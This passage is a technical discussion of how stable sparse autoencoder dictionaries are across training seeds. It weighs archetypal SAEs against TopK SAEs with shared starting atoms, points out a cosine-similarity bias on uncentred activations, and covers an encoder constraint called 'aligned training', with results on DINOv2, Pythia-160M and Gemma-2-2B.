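Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require each atom to be a weighted average of representative data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The representative points are the centres of k-means clusters of the activations. A relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance from such an average. Fel and colleagues reported that restricting the atoms in this way made the dictionaries more stable.

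Brzozowski and Chung attribute the improvement to the starting point. In the standard implementation, every run uses the same cluster centres as its initial atoms. Because the dictionaries are identical before training, their similarity afterwards does not show that different starting points lead to the same solution.

To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting atoms. They tested it on image features from DINOv2 and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average matched cosine, so lower values mean more agreement.

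| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With a shared starting point, ordinary SAEs agreed with each other more than archetypal ones did, and their reconstruction was only slightly worse. In another experiment on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs random starting points too. After 50 million tokens, the average nearest-neighbour distance was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this setting. They used one set of hyperparameters and a single class of images, so the constraint might help elsewhere.

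Brzozowski and Chung also criticise using cosine similarity on data that are not centred at zero. If all activations share a large average vector, the cluster centres point in roughly its direction, and even unrelated atoms look similar. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before subtracting the mean and 0.002 afterwards. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

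Unnoticed shared starting points can also affect other comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, which may have helped other researchers match features across its layers. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order the same across seeds. Lim and colleagues think this makes the dictionaries easier to match, so completely independent runs might agree less.

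Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a remedy of their own that constrains the encoder. For each atom dᵢ, they require the matching encoder row wᵢ to satisfy

wᵢᵀdᵢ = 1

Before any offset, an input equal to dᵢ then gives that atom a score of exactly 1. In ordinary SAEs, many atoms have an inner product near 1, but a substantial group are near 0, and atoms with low values are less likely to have a counterpart in another SAE. To enforce the rule, the method trains an unrestricted vector aᵢ and computes the encoder row from it:

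wᵢ = aᵢ + dᵢ(1 − aᵢᵀdᵢ)/‖dᵢ‖²

On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 atoms, aligned TopK SAEs agreed more closely across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. The method also left almost no dead atoms. This may explain part of the improvement, because dead atoms lower the average nearest-neighbour cosine, which was the measure of agreement.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint removes a freedom to rotate that lets different seeds reach different dictionaries. The constraint may make training more likely to reach similar solutions, but it cannot make the solution unique, because it does not rule out any dictionary. If the atoms have length 1, setting each encoder row equal to its atom always satisfies the constraint. For example, the two orthonormal dictionaries in three dimensions both satisfy it, although they have no matching atoms.
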